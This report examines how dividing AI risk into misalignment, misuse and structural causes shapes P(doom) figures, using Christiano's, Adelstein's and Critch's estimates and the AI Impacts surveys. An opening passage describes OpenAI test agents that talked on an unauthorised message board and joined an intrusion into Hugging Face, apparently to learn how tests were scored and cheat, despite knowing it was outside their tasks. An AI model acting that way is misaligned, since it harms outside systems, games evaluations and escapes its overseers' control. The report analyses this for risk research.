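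METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even after recognising in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. These findings point to misalignment.

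But OpenAI also describes failures by people. It had not given the agents the safeguards it uses for customers. In tests after the incident, ChatGPT's usual setup could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitoring tools that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it wasn't running them on the original tests. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and the internet without permission. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, a monitoring tool also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and OpenAI let the run continue.

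| Event | Was the harm intended? | Nearest cause | Most preventable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed release (invented) | No | The AI system | The race, or one careless laboratory |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes, by the hackers | Claude, working for the hackers | Probably the hackers' access to Claude |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Not by OpenAI | The AI agents | Probably the missing safeguards |

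The last column is the least certain. OpenAI measured the hundredfold drop itself, after the event, with an evaluation it built for the purpose. Even if the figure is right, better safeguards would have contained agents that were still willing to attack strangers' computers to pass a test. Someone worried about much more capable systems might reasonably care more about that willingness than about the safeguards.

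There may also be a structural cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since admitted that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Competition may be pushing all three companies to rush tests of powerful models. The companies may also train their models in similar ways and have underestimated the same abilities, in which case slowing down might not have helped much.

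Wijk and colleagues could not settle this in their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training. METR has called for independent investigators to find the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. A dataset compiled from news reports will rarely have this information, so its causal tags will tend to record the most immediate cause.

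The breach also tests the argument about blame. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called the attack "accidental", the kind of wording Krueger dislikes, but people still blamed OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to demand more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. This is some evidence for Wentworth and Shah's view of the word, though not much, because the victim was a well-known company that had announced the attack itself. People might react differently if the harm were spread thinly over millions of strangers.

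### Why the probabilities can't simply be added

The chance of at least one of two events is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI at 10%, and another puts the risk of one caused by competition between developers at 12%. If 8 percentage points of each estimate refer to the same events, in which competition leads to the release of a misaligned system, the combined risk is 14%, not the 22% obtained by adding the two estimates. The forecasters can't make this correction unless they say which mixed cases they included.

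A strict rule would prevent the double counting, but the categories would still affect one another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect better alignment, other things being equal, to make an AI takeover less likely but misuse more feasible, since nobody can use an AGI to seize power without being able to steer it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that AI turns out to be uncontrollable and, if it is controllable, a 10% chance that somebody uses it to seize power. Progress in alignment then lowers the chance of uncontrollable AI to 20%.

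| | Before the progress | After the progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI is uncontrollable | 40% | 20% |
| AI is controllable | 60% | 80% |
| Someone uses controllable AI to seize power | 10% of 60% = 6% | 10% of 80% = 8% |
| AI is uncontrollable or someone seizes power | 46% | 28% |

The probability of a power grab rises by a third, even though people's ambitions have not changed. Alignment is still well worth having in this example, because the total risk falls by 18 percentage points. But adding an alignment optimist's 20% for uncontrollable AI to an alignment pessimist's 6% for power grabs gives a total of 26%, which neither of them believes.

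The table also treats every case of uncontrollable AI as a catastrophe. If *u* is the chance that AI is uncontrollable, *c* the chance of catastrophe in that case, and *g* the chance of a catastrophic power grab if AI is controllable, then

total risk = u × c + (1 − u) × g.

Lowering *u* reduces the total only if *c* is greater than *g*. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI would have only a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, and keeps the 10% estimate for power grabs, should expect the same progress in alignment to raise the total from 8% to 9%. This combination of beliefs would be unusual but consistent.

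Holding *g* fixed is also too simple, because the techniques themselves can help people who mean harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to somebody who wants to make a weapon. Training it to refuse harmful requests counters this, but users often find ways round the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. The developers of one such method, constitutional AI, acknowledged that it would make harmful systems easier to train. The secret loyalties that worry Davidson would also require developers to be good at giving a model the aims they choose.

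How much a technique adds to the risk depends partly on who can use it. Anybody who can send a model messages can try to trick it, but directly changing its internal representations requires access to its inner workings. Usually only the developer has that access, unless it publishes the weights or somebody steals them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think we have to choose between takeover and misuse. A system might have goals that are limited in time and scope, or be aligned with the interests of everyone it could affect and so refuse to help one group against the rest. Partial alignment might also be enough to prevent a takeover without giving anyone the reliable control needed for a long campaign of conquest. But they warn that a partially aligned system could instead be too poorly aligned to prevent a takeover, yet obedient enough to help someone cause a single catastrophe. Two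 forecasters who agree on how likely alignment is to succeed may therefore disagree about misuse because they expect different kinds of success.

### Categories as a guide to remedies

If AI risks fell into natural categories, researchers would probably agree more on how many there are. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists schemes with two, three and four categories. One scheme groups accidents with misuse and contrasts both with misalignment, whereas the older division contrasted accidents with misuse. Another has a separate category for organisational risks, where the missing safeguards at OpenAI would fit well.

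The best defence of these schemes is that they were mostly not designed for adding up probabilities. Shah and colleagues group risks by which defences would help, and say their list is "not a categorization". Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes because there is no adversary. Against misuse, a developer can test whether a model is able to cause serious harm and, if it is, protect the model and restrict access to it. Reducing misalignment starts with good oversight of the system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly divides risks by who is mainly responsible, to find places to intervene. It accepts that misuse can lead to misalignment and that pressure from the wider system can make individual failures worse.

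OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach addresses several causes of one event. OpenAI says it has isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them, and it has made clearer rules about who can halt a run. OpenAI could adopt all of these measures without deciding which cause was the real one. A company that classified the breach as misalignment and changed only its training would have failed to address much of what went wrong.

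Krueger partly accepts this defence. He thinks the division into accidents and misuse was a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early paper, where it helped show that AI can do harm without anyone intending it. But he objects to using the division to understand what kind of problem AI is, because people then overlook the incentives.

The defence works least well for structural risk. Shah and colleagues expect some of their technical work to help with structural risks, but these risks still tend to need separate remedies. By their own standard, "structural risk" is hardly a category, since its members mainly have in common that the measures for misuse and misalignment aren't enough. A government that learns a risk is structural knows it can't leave the matter to one company's engineers, but still doesn't know whether to negotiate a treaty, tax automation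 or change who is liable for damage.

Someone who wants both a total and a guide to remedies can first estimate the chance of any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI, counting each possible event once, and then estimate how much each remedy would reduce that chance. The reductions may add up to more than the total, as they did in the alignment and racing example, because a catastrophe can have several causes and removing any one of them may be enough to prevent it.

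## How the same beliefs produce different headline numbers

Paul Christiano, who led language model alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, is one of the few people to have published a breakdown of their P(doom). In April 2023 he discussed the risk on the podcast Bankless, and journalists reported very different numbers from the same interview. Al-Sibai's article was headlined *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, while TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the chance at 50%.

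Both outlets' numbers came from Christiano. He said there was something like a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He also said, as Fortune (2023) reported, that the overall chance of doom shortly after human-level AI might be as high as 50%. He then gave a separate figure for each outcome in *My views on "doom"* (2023), largely because people had misread numbers he had quoted on a podcast.

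### Four answers from one person

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 percentage points are for takeover by systems that humans build, and 7 are for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds.

He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those percentage points, and deaths without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war, account for the other 9.

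His highest figure, 46%, was for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within the same ten years. He got it by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

These figures overlap, but we can rearrange them into outcomes that don't.

| Outcome | Probability | Counts as takeover | Counts as most people dying | Counts as a ruined future |
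|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die within ten years | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most people survive those ten years | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI doesn't take over, but most people die | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most people live and AI doesn't take over, but humanity ruins its future anyway | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **100%** | **22%** | **20%** | **46%** |

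Christiano could truthfully have given his P(doom) as 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what counted as doom. He thought only the 15% guess had much to do with his day job. The highest figure is about four times the lowest, but all five reflect the same beliefs.

The answers of 20% and 22% have only 11 percentage points in common, even though they look interchangeable. If every AI takeover were prevented and nothing else changed, the 22% would fall to zero, but the 20% would fall only to 9%.

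Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The difference between 20% and 22% is therefore too small to be meaningful. The difference between 11% and 46% is harder to dismiss, because it is about a factor of four, while the answers in his example vary only by a factor of two.

None of these figures is a probability of human extinction, and by "most humans" Christiano meant more than half. One reader guessed that everyone would die in fewer than 70% of the cases in which most people do, which would put extinction within the ten years below 14%. The same reader pointed out that the share of takeovers that kill most people isn't necessarily half, since the 11% leaves out later deaths. If another 3% of futures involved a takeover that killed most people after the ten years, the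 share would be 14 out of 22, or 64%.

Lists of famous people's estimates omit these distinctions. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander listed Christiano's estimate as 10–20%, below those of the average person working on AI alignment (about 30%) and the forecaster Eli Lifland (35%). If he had used the 46% that Christiano published a month later, Christiano's estimate would have been above both. Whether that would have been fairer depends on what the others were estimating.

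### The discussion under Christiano's post

One commenter on the post estimated an 80–90% chance of an irreversibly ruined future, and said they had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. The comment is a rare record of how far apart two people seemed before they matched definitions.

With the commenter at 85% and Christiano at 20%, the apparent gap was 65 percentage points. With Christiano's actual figure of 46%, the gap was 39 points. The mismatch therefore accounted for 26 points, or 40% of the apparent disagreement, and the other 60% was real. More than half of the gap also remains if the commenter's figure is 80% or 90%.

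The commenter also asked what to call the event with the 46% probability. "AI risk" seemed wrong, because Christiano wouldn't attribute much of the 46% to AI. He thought it quite possible that AI would speed the world up so much that something else killed us soon afterwards. He wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI", though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. The test of whether a catastrophe would have happened without AI would include these deaths if the speed-up made them possible. Someone suggested "x-risk driven by explosive (technological) growth", which is more accurate but unlikely to be widely used.

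Another commenter thought that many of their own numbers were close to Christiano's, but was more sceptical about catastrophes without a takeover. This person thought it somewhat more likely that people would solve alignment before AI could take over the world than the reverse, by 60% to 40%. They gave misuse a 10% chance of being existentially bad, and reserved 33% for futures that didn't fit any of their categories. The resulting figures were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of either kind, 36% for things going fine and 33% for the unknown. One calculation that gives these results is

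P(misuse catastrophe) = 67% × 10% ≈ 7%

P(takeover) = 67% × 90% × 40% ≈ 24%.

Christiano and the commenter give almost identical estimates when counting only AI takeover, at 22% and 24%. But Christiano sees a 24% chance of catastrophe without a takeover, and the commenter only 7%. The commenter thought the world was very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano replied that he thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, because nothing outside it would push it back on course. The commenter agreed with all of this.

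Christiano and the commenter agreed on a summary, yet their totals differ by 15 points. Part of the gap may come from the 33% of futures that the commenter left unclassified. If half of those turned out to be catastrophes, the commenter's total would rise to about 47%, almost exactly Christiano's. The commenter explained the numbers that did match by saying that explicit probabilities in this area carry little information.

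In a third exchange, the estimates differed partly because they assumed different levels of effort to prevent disaster. One commenter put the chance of disaster at more than 95% if governance is absent or mostly ineffective, while Christiano's 22% for takeover assumed realistic efforts to prevent it. Christiano said he might put takeover at 50% with no policy effort at all, which would narrow the gap from about 73 points to about 45. If nobody ever made any effort to avoid takeover, he thought 80–90% might be right, provided nothing else went wrong first.

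This settles less of the disagreement than it seems to, because the commenter then explained that they had meant insufficient effort, not no effort. A probability above 95% is much easier to defend on that condition, because saying that the protection was insufficient nearly implies that the disaster happened. Christiano also had doubts about his side of the comparison, since it isn't clear what a world with no effort would look like, or whether a company's ordinary caution would count as effort.

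### An optimist's two numbers

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, gave two figures in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The lower one, 2.6%, is his probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He listed five possible protections against this and estimated the chance that each would work if the others didn't. The table converts these estimates, so each row gives the chance that the protection fails.

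| Step towards catastrophe | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training doesn't align them | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods don't work either | 30% | 8.1% |
| People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

Most of Adelstein's optimism comes from the two alignment steps. Someone who was certain that both kinds of alignment would fail, but accepted his other numbers, would get about 29%, higher than Christiano's estimate for takeover. Adelstein found even his own estimate of 2.6% appalling. He reckoned that, at that probability, a misaligned superintelligence was much more likely to kill you than a car accident.

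His other estimate was about an 8% chance that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. That makes catastrophes without misalignment about three times as likely as those with it. If the two don't overlap, his total is 10.6%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the five steps leave out misuse, gradual disempowerment and dangers nobody has thought of. He acknowledged Adelstein's separate 8% but insisted that doom from superintelligence is still doom, whether a mistake or misuse caused it. For anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence, he is right, and 10.6% is the more relevant of Adelstein's numbers.

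Harms also objected to multiplying the probabilities of the stages, partly because Carlsmith had admitted that giving every stage a moderate probability biases the total downward. Harms showed that the same habit can also push a total up. If surviving superintelligence for a century means surviving it every year, and a 99% chance seems reasonable for each year, the chance of destruction over the century is 63%. Adelstein had anticipated the objection. He answered that he was estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier protections had failed, and that people also make mistakes by forgetting to multiply. Either way, the objection doesn't apply to Adelstein's 8% estimate, which he didn't build from stages.

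We can now compare Adelstein with Christiano on the same two counts.

| What the estimate includes | Christiano | Adelstein | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover or disempowerment by misaligned AI | 22% | 2.6% | 19.4 | 8.5 |
| Other causes as well | 46% | 10.6% | 35.4 | 4.3 |

When Christiano and Adelstein both count broadly, the ratio between their estimates halves, while the gap in percentage points nearly doubles. This is because Christiano adds 24 points to an estimate of 22%, which roughly doubles it, while Adelstein adds 8 points to an estimate of 2.6%, which quadruples it. Comparing odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, gives a result closer to the ratio. Christiano's odds are about eleven times Adelstein's on the narrow count and seven times on the broad one.

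I think counting more causes has brought the two closer together by one measure but not by another. The gap in percentage points, which is the right measure of how many more catastrophes Christiano expects, has grown. They disagree somewhat less when compared by odds, which may be a better measure of whether they see the world in roughly the same way. A writer who reports only one measure can make the choice of categories look either harmful or helpful.

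Comparing figures that measure different outcomes can exaggerate a disagreement or hide it. Christiano's 46% is about 18 times Adelstein's 2.6%, which overstates how much they disagree on either measure. But Christiano's 11%, for a takeover that kills most people, is almost the same as Adelstein's 10.6% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI-related cause. A reader who compared these two figures as "P(doom)" would wrongly conclude that Adelstein agreed with Christiano, who is more pessimistic.

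Even the figures in the table don't match perfectly, partly because their time horizons differ. Adelstein told Harms that, for the first step, he was thinking of superintelligence arriving at any point until the very distant future, whereas Christiano's broad estimate covers only the ten years after powerful AI. If Adelstein had used Christiano's window, his 2.6% could only have been lower, so matching the dates would widen the narrow gap slightly.

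Matching the outcomes would probably have a larger effect, in the opposite direction. Christiano's last 15 points include unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy, which needn't involve extinction or anyone losing power. Adelstein left such futures out of both his numbers, although he thinks most of the value we stand to lose will be lost in futures that are merely much worse than they could have been. He gave no probability for such futures. If he had, and had used Christiano's threshold for what to count, his total might have come much closer to 46%. If their time horizons matched, the 35-point gap would therefore be an upper limit on their disagreement, which nobody can measure from what the two have published.

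Adelstein also endorsed a view he quoted from the philosopher William MacAskill, that the existential risk from AI takeover is high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%". This range covers only takeover, since MacAskill mentioned human coups and concentration of power as further challenges on the same scale. Adelstein's 2.6% and Christiano's 22% are both in it. MacAskill used the range to rule out near-certainty in either direction, but it is too wide to show that people whose estimates fall within it agree.

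### Extinction with obedient AI

Andrew Critch counts only extinction, yet his estimate is far higher than Christiano's. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance that humanity won't survive the development of AI at about 85%, and divided it into two parts.

The first is a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 28 of those points on events before 2030 that would leave everyone dead before 2040. The second is an additional 50% chance that humanity survives that period but gradually hands the Earth over to AI and dies out, perhaps through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He placed 40 of those points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

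Critch calls the second process industrial dehumanization. Industries that machines need, such as mining, manufacturing and freight, would grow, while industries that serve only people, such as farming, health care and education, would shrink. He expects this to be partly deliberate. In his experience, more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal, and he expects a minority of this size to gain power as the economy stops depending on people. The AI systems involved might do exactly what these people ask.

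That makes the 50% hard to classify. The AI isn't misaligned with its users, so a narrow estimate leaves it out. Some of the people involved accept the result, which sounds like misuse, but they succeed because competition rewards them, which sounds structural. (Critch's own motive for the estimate was practical. He had started a healthcare company, partly to strengthen an industry that has a commercial interest in keeping humans alive.)

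Critch did, however, avoid counting anything twice. When a commenter asked whether the two parts overlapped, he answered that if people lose control of an AI system and it then builds an economy that kills them, he counts this only in the 35%. That is why he wrote "additional", and why he can add his two figures, unlike most people who give such estimates.

Critch's P(doom) is 35% on a narrow count and 85% on a broad one. The choice of count changes his estimate by 50 percentage points, more than it changes Christiano's or Adelstein's.

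| | Misaligned AI only | Other causes as well | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelstein | 2.6% | 10.6% | Extinction or disempowerment |
| Christiano | 22% | 46% | Takeover, most people dying, or (broad count only) another irreversible loss |
| Critch | 35% | 85% | Extinction only |

The gap between Adelstein and Critch is 32 percentage points in the first column and 74 in the second. For these three people, at least, leaving out misuse and structural causes makes their disagreement look smaller. Amodei's 10–25% belongs with the second column because it combines several causes, though it could be mistaken for a first-column estimate because its range includes Christiano's 22%.

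The figures in the table are still not fully comparable, because Critch's would be higher if he counted outcomes that people survive. Christiano's figures for most people dying, which are 11% through takeover and 20% from all causes, are a closer match in severity. Critch's figures are 24 points higher than these on the narrow count and 65 points higher on the broad one. But Christiano's figures cover only the first ten years after powerful AI arrives. Critch thought AGI would most likely arrive before the end of 2029, and in his gradual scenario the last people die between 2040 and 2050, so some of the deaths he expects might come too late to be counted. This matters less for Christiano's 46%, which includes irreversible damage even if people have not yet died. Critch's 85% is 39 points higher than that figure, the same gap as with the commenter who said 80–90%.

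### When the gap nearly closes

Using the same definition sometimes removes almost the whole gap between two people's estimates. According to another comment under Christiano's post, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave a P(doom) of about 12% on the podcast Doom Debates, and a probability of at least 9% that humanity will be extinct by 2050. The commenter's own P(doom) was about 60%, but their probability of extinction by 2050 was only 10%.

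Buterin and the commenter are 48 percentage points apart on P(doom) but perhaps one point apart on extinction by 2050. They still disagree about a great deal. Extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's P(doom) but a sixth of the commenter's. The commenter's other 50 points are for later extinction or disasters that people survive. The commenter thought Buterin was overconfident about how quickly doom would kill everyone, and suspected that on reflection he would raise his P(doom) and leave his 9% for extinction by 2050 roughly where it was.

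## What surveys show about the wording of the question

In the best-known surveys of AI researchers, a question covering more kinds of catastrophe has twice received a lower estimate than a narrower one. The broader question should get the higher estimate if respondents pay attention to what it covers. Christiano, Adelstein and Critch each gave a higher number for the wider event, as expected, since they had defined the events themselves before estimating them. Survey respondents answer questions that someone else has defined, and they may never have thought about the definitions before.

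### Two wordings and a reversal

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those reached. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in October 2025.

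Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause named in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
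| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

The general wording asks for a broad estimate. The loss-of-control wording is close to a narrow one, because it leaves out the terrorist or dictator whose AI system obeys him, though it may let in some cases of gradual disempowerment. If people can't control advanced AI and die out as a result, then advances in AI have surely caused their extinction. Every catastrophe covered by the loss-of-control wording should therefore also be covered by the general one, and

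P(catastrophe from loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances).

The answers broke this rule in both years. Subtracting one 2023 mean from the other to estimate the risk from misuse and other causes gives 16.2% − 19.4%, or minus 3.2%.

No individual researcher gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one wording. But the wordings were assigned at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average. Taken together, the groups rated a narrower event as more likely than a broader one that includes it, like a person who thinks a fatal car crash is more likely than a fatal accident of any kind.

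Luck is not a good explanation. The 2023 answers had standard deviations of 23 and 26 percentage points, which gives the gap between the two means a standard error of

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The actual gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times as large, and chance would produce a gap that size less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but too few people answered for it to be convincing by itself.

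The medians make the effect of the wording look bigger than it is. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of researchers who gave at least 10% was 51% for the loss-of-control wording and at least 41% for each of the others. A difference of at most about 10 percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

The mean, on the other hand, was lower with a deadline (14.4%) than without one (16.2%), as logic requires, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. So there is no sign that the researchers ignored every limit in the question. The problem is the limit on causes, which is the one that matters for comparing narrow and broad estimates.

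### Why the narrower question might get the higher answer

One explanation is that a named cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. Respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of a way for humanity to die out, whereas the phrase "human inability to control" AI gives them most of a scenario. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. If this explanation is right, naming terrorists or dictators in the question should also raise the estimates, and the estimates for separate causes might add up to much more than the estimate for AI in general.

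Another explanation is that respondents disagreed about what "causing" meant. Somebody reading quickly could take the loss-of-control wording to ask how likely extinction would be *if* people were unable to control advanced AI. That is a conditional probability, and it can easily be higher than the overall risk. Only a few people would need to read the question this way. Suppose those who read it as intended gave 14% on average, and those who read it as conditional gave 50%. If 15% of respondents took the conditional reading, the mean would be

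0.85 × 14% + 0.15 × 50% = 19.4%,

which is exactly what AI Impacts found.

Some researchers may also have misunderstood the general wording. They may think that "AI advances" cause extinction only when the technology itself does the damage, and that people are the cause when they fail to control it. On that reading, loss of control isn't part of the wider event, so their answers would be coherent, but to a different question from the one AI Impacts meant to ask.

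The spread of the answers slightly supports the conditional reading. Under the general wording, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5%, the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of researchers exceeded, can't have been higher than 24%. Under the loss-of-control wording, the middle half covered 29 points, so the upper quartile was at least 29%. The upper quartile was therefore at least five points higher under that wording, as we would expect if a minority had answered a more alarming question. But a vivid story might also affect some people much more than others, which would produce the same pattern.

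AI Impacts could distinguish between the explanations fairly easily by showing both questions to the same people. Those who had been swayed by the story would probably notice the contradiction and correct it, while those who thought the questions were about different events would keep both answers. AI Impacts could also ask for the chance that people lose control and the chance of catastrophe if they do, then multiply the two.

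Researchers do worry about misuse. In 2023, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and the same share said so of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. As Grace and colleagues point out, though, these answers don't show whether people find a scenario likely or just disastrous. A researcher might expect a great deal of misuse and still think that humanity would survive it. That could explain why including misuse doesn't make the broad estimate much higher than the narrow one, but not why the broad estimate is lower.

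### What researchers mention unprompted

Some critics think the whole approach is wrong. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves them no way to describe the risk differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the broader complaint that attention to speculative scenarios distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

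O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, only 3% named existential risk.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
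| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

(O'Donovan and colleagues call the second row "misuse", but it mostly isn't misuse as this report uses the word, since nobody need intend any harm.)

They conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The 3% doesn't establish that, because a question about the single greatest worry doesn't record second choices. A researcher might well put the chance of human extinction at 10% and still worry more about fake videos, because those already exist. The AI Impacts results show the same mixture of views. In 2023, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

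In answer to the open question, researchers mention malicious use more often than alignment and existential risk combined. Someone asked about "future AI advances" may therefore think first of criminals and propaganda, and reasonably doubt that these could wipe out humanity. The "inability to control" wording makes respondents consider a scenario they might not otherwise have thought of. This supports the first explanation, that naming a cause raises the estimate, but only indirectly, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

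Katja Grace, who has led all four editions of the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust it is. One common suspicion is that researchers who already fear AI are more likely to take part. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts described the subject only vaguely in the 2023 invitations, and the journal version reports that most of the groups compared responded at similar rates. Neither point addresses the reversal, which would be just as strange if every respondent feared AI.

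### The edition published in September 2026

AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis includes 1,580 researchers. Under the general wording, their median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

AI researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled in about a year, from 5% in 2023 to 10%. In 2023, the median was already twice as high on the loss-of-control question as on the general one. The mean rose by 2.1 points between the two editions, less than the 3.2 points that came from changing the wording. The apparent trend in opinion is therefore no larger than the effect of the wording, so comparisons between editions should use figures from the same question.

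It is harder to tell whether the reversal happened a third time, because Portfolio gives no separate figure for the loss-of-control wording, only a mean of 18.2% for all three versions combined. If about half the participants got the general wording, as in 2023, those who got the other two must have averaged about 18.1%. That could be 20% for loss of control and 16% for the version with a deadline, which would be another reversal, or 18% for each, which would mean the effect has almost disappeared.

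The new edition repeated an older oddity. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date at which every occupation could be automated at 2098. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. In 2023 the gap was even wider, with dates of 2047 and 2116. The answers also depended on how AI Impacts asked for a date. Those who gave a year for a fixed probability put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. The estimates of extinction risk are quite stable by comparison.

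### Lists of outcomes and example odds

The form of a question can affect risk estimates more than the event it describes. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked participants to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. It gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The median for that category was 5% and the mean was 9%.

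We would expect a higher mean than the 16.2% from the general wording, because assuming that such capable machines will exist should make an AI catastrophe more likely, and "extremely bad" could cover outcomes besides extinction. Some participants may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, which would lower the mean. The format probably matters too. Participants who have to divide 100% among all the outcomes will think about the good ones, and any probability they give those leaves less for the bad ones. The questions that mentioned only extinction and disempowerment didn't require participants to divide the 100% this way.

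In a related 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when they asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in different ways. According to Grace and colleagues, the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude and were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events.

A difference of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, would turn an estimate of 5% into one in 20 million. The choice among misalignment, misuse and structural risk has a far smaller effect. Christiano's highest and lowest versions of P(doom) differed by a factor of about four.

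A likely reason is that people who think something is very improbable don't know how to express this as a percentage. They write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind, even if they think the event is much less likely than that. An example such as the odds of being struck by lightning would remind them that they can give much smaller numbers. The lower answers aren't necessarily correct, though, because examples that are all extremely unlikely may suggest that the right answer is extremely small too. Most college graduates have no better basis for saying "one in 20 million" than for saying "5%".

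Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might not be as easily influenced, because they are trained to work with numbers. They also found that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which suggests that further reflection wouldn't sharply lower the estimates. But people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to spend time thinking about one, so this finding can't replace an experiment that gives half the researchers a list of example odds.

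Specialists who answer in the same format can disagree just as widely. In the tournament, about 90% of the experts and forecasters who gave a figure above zero put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between roughly one in a million and 37%.

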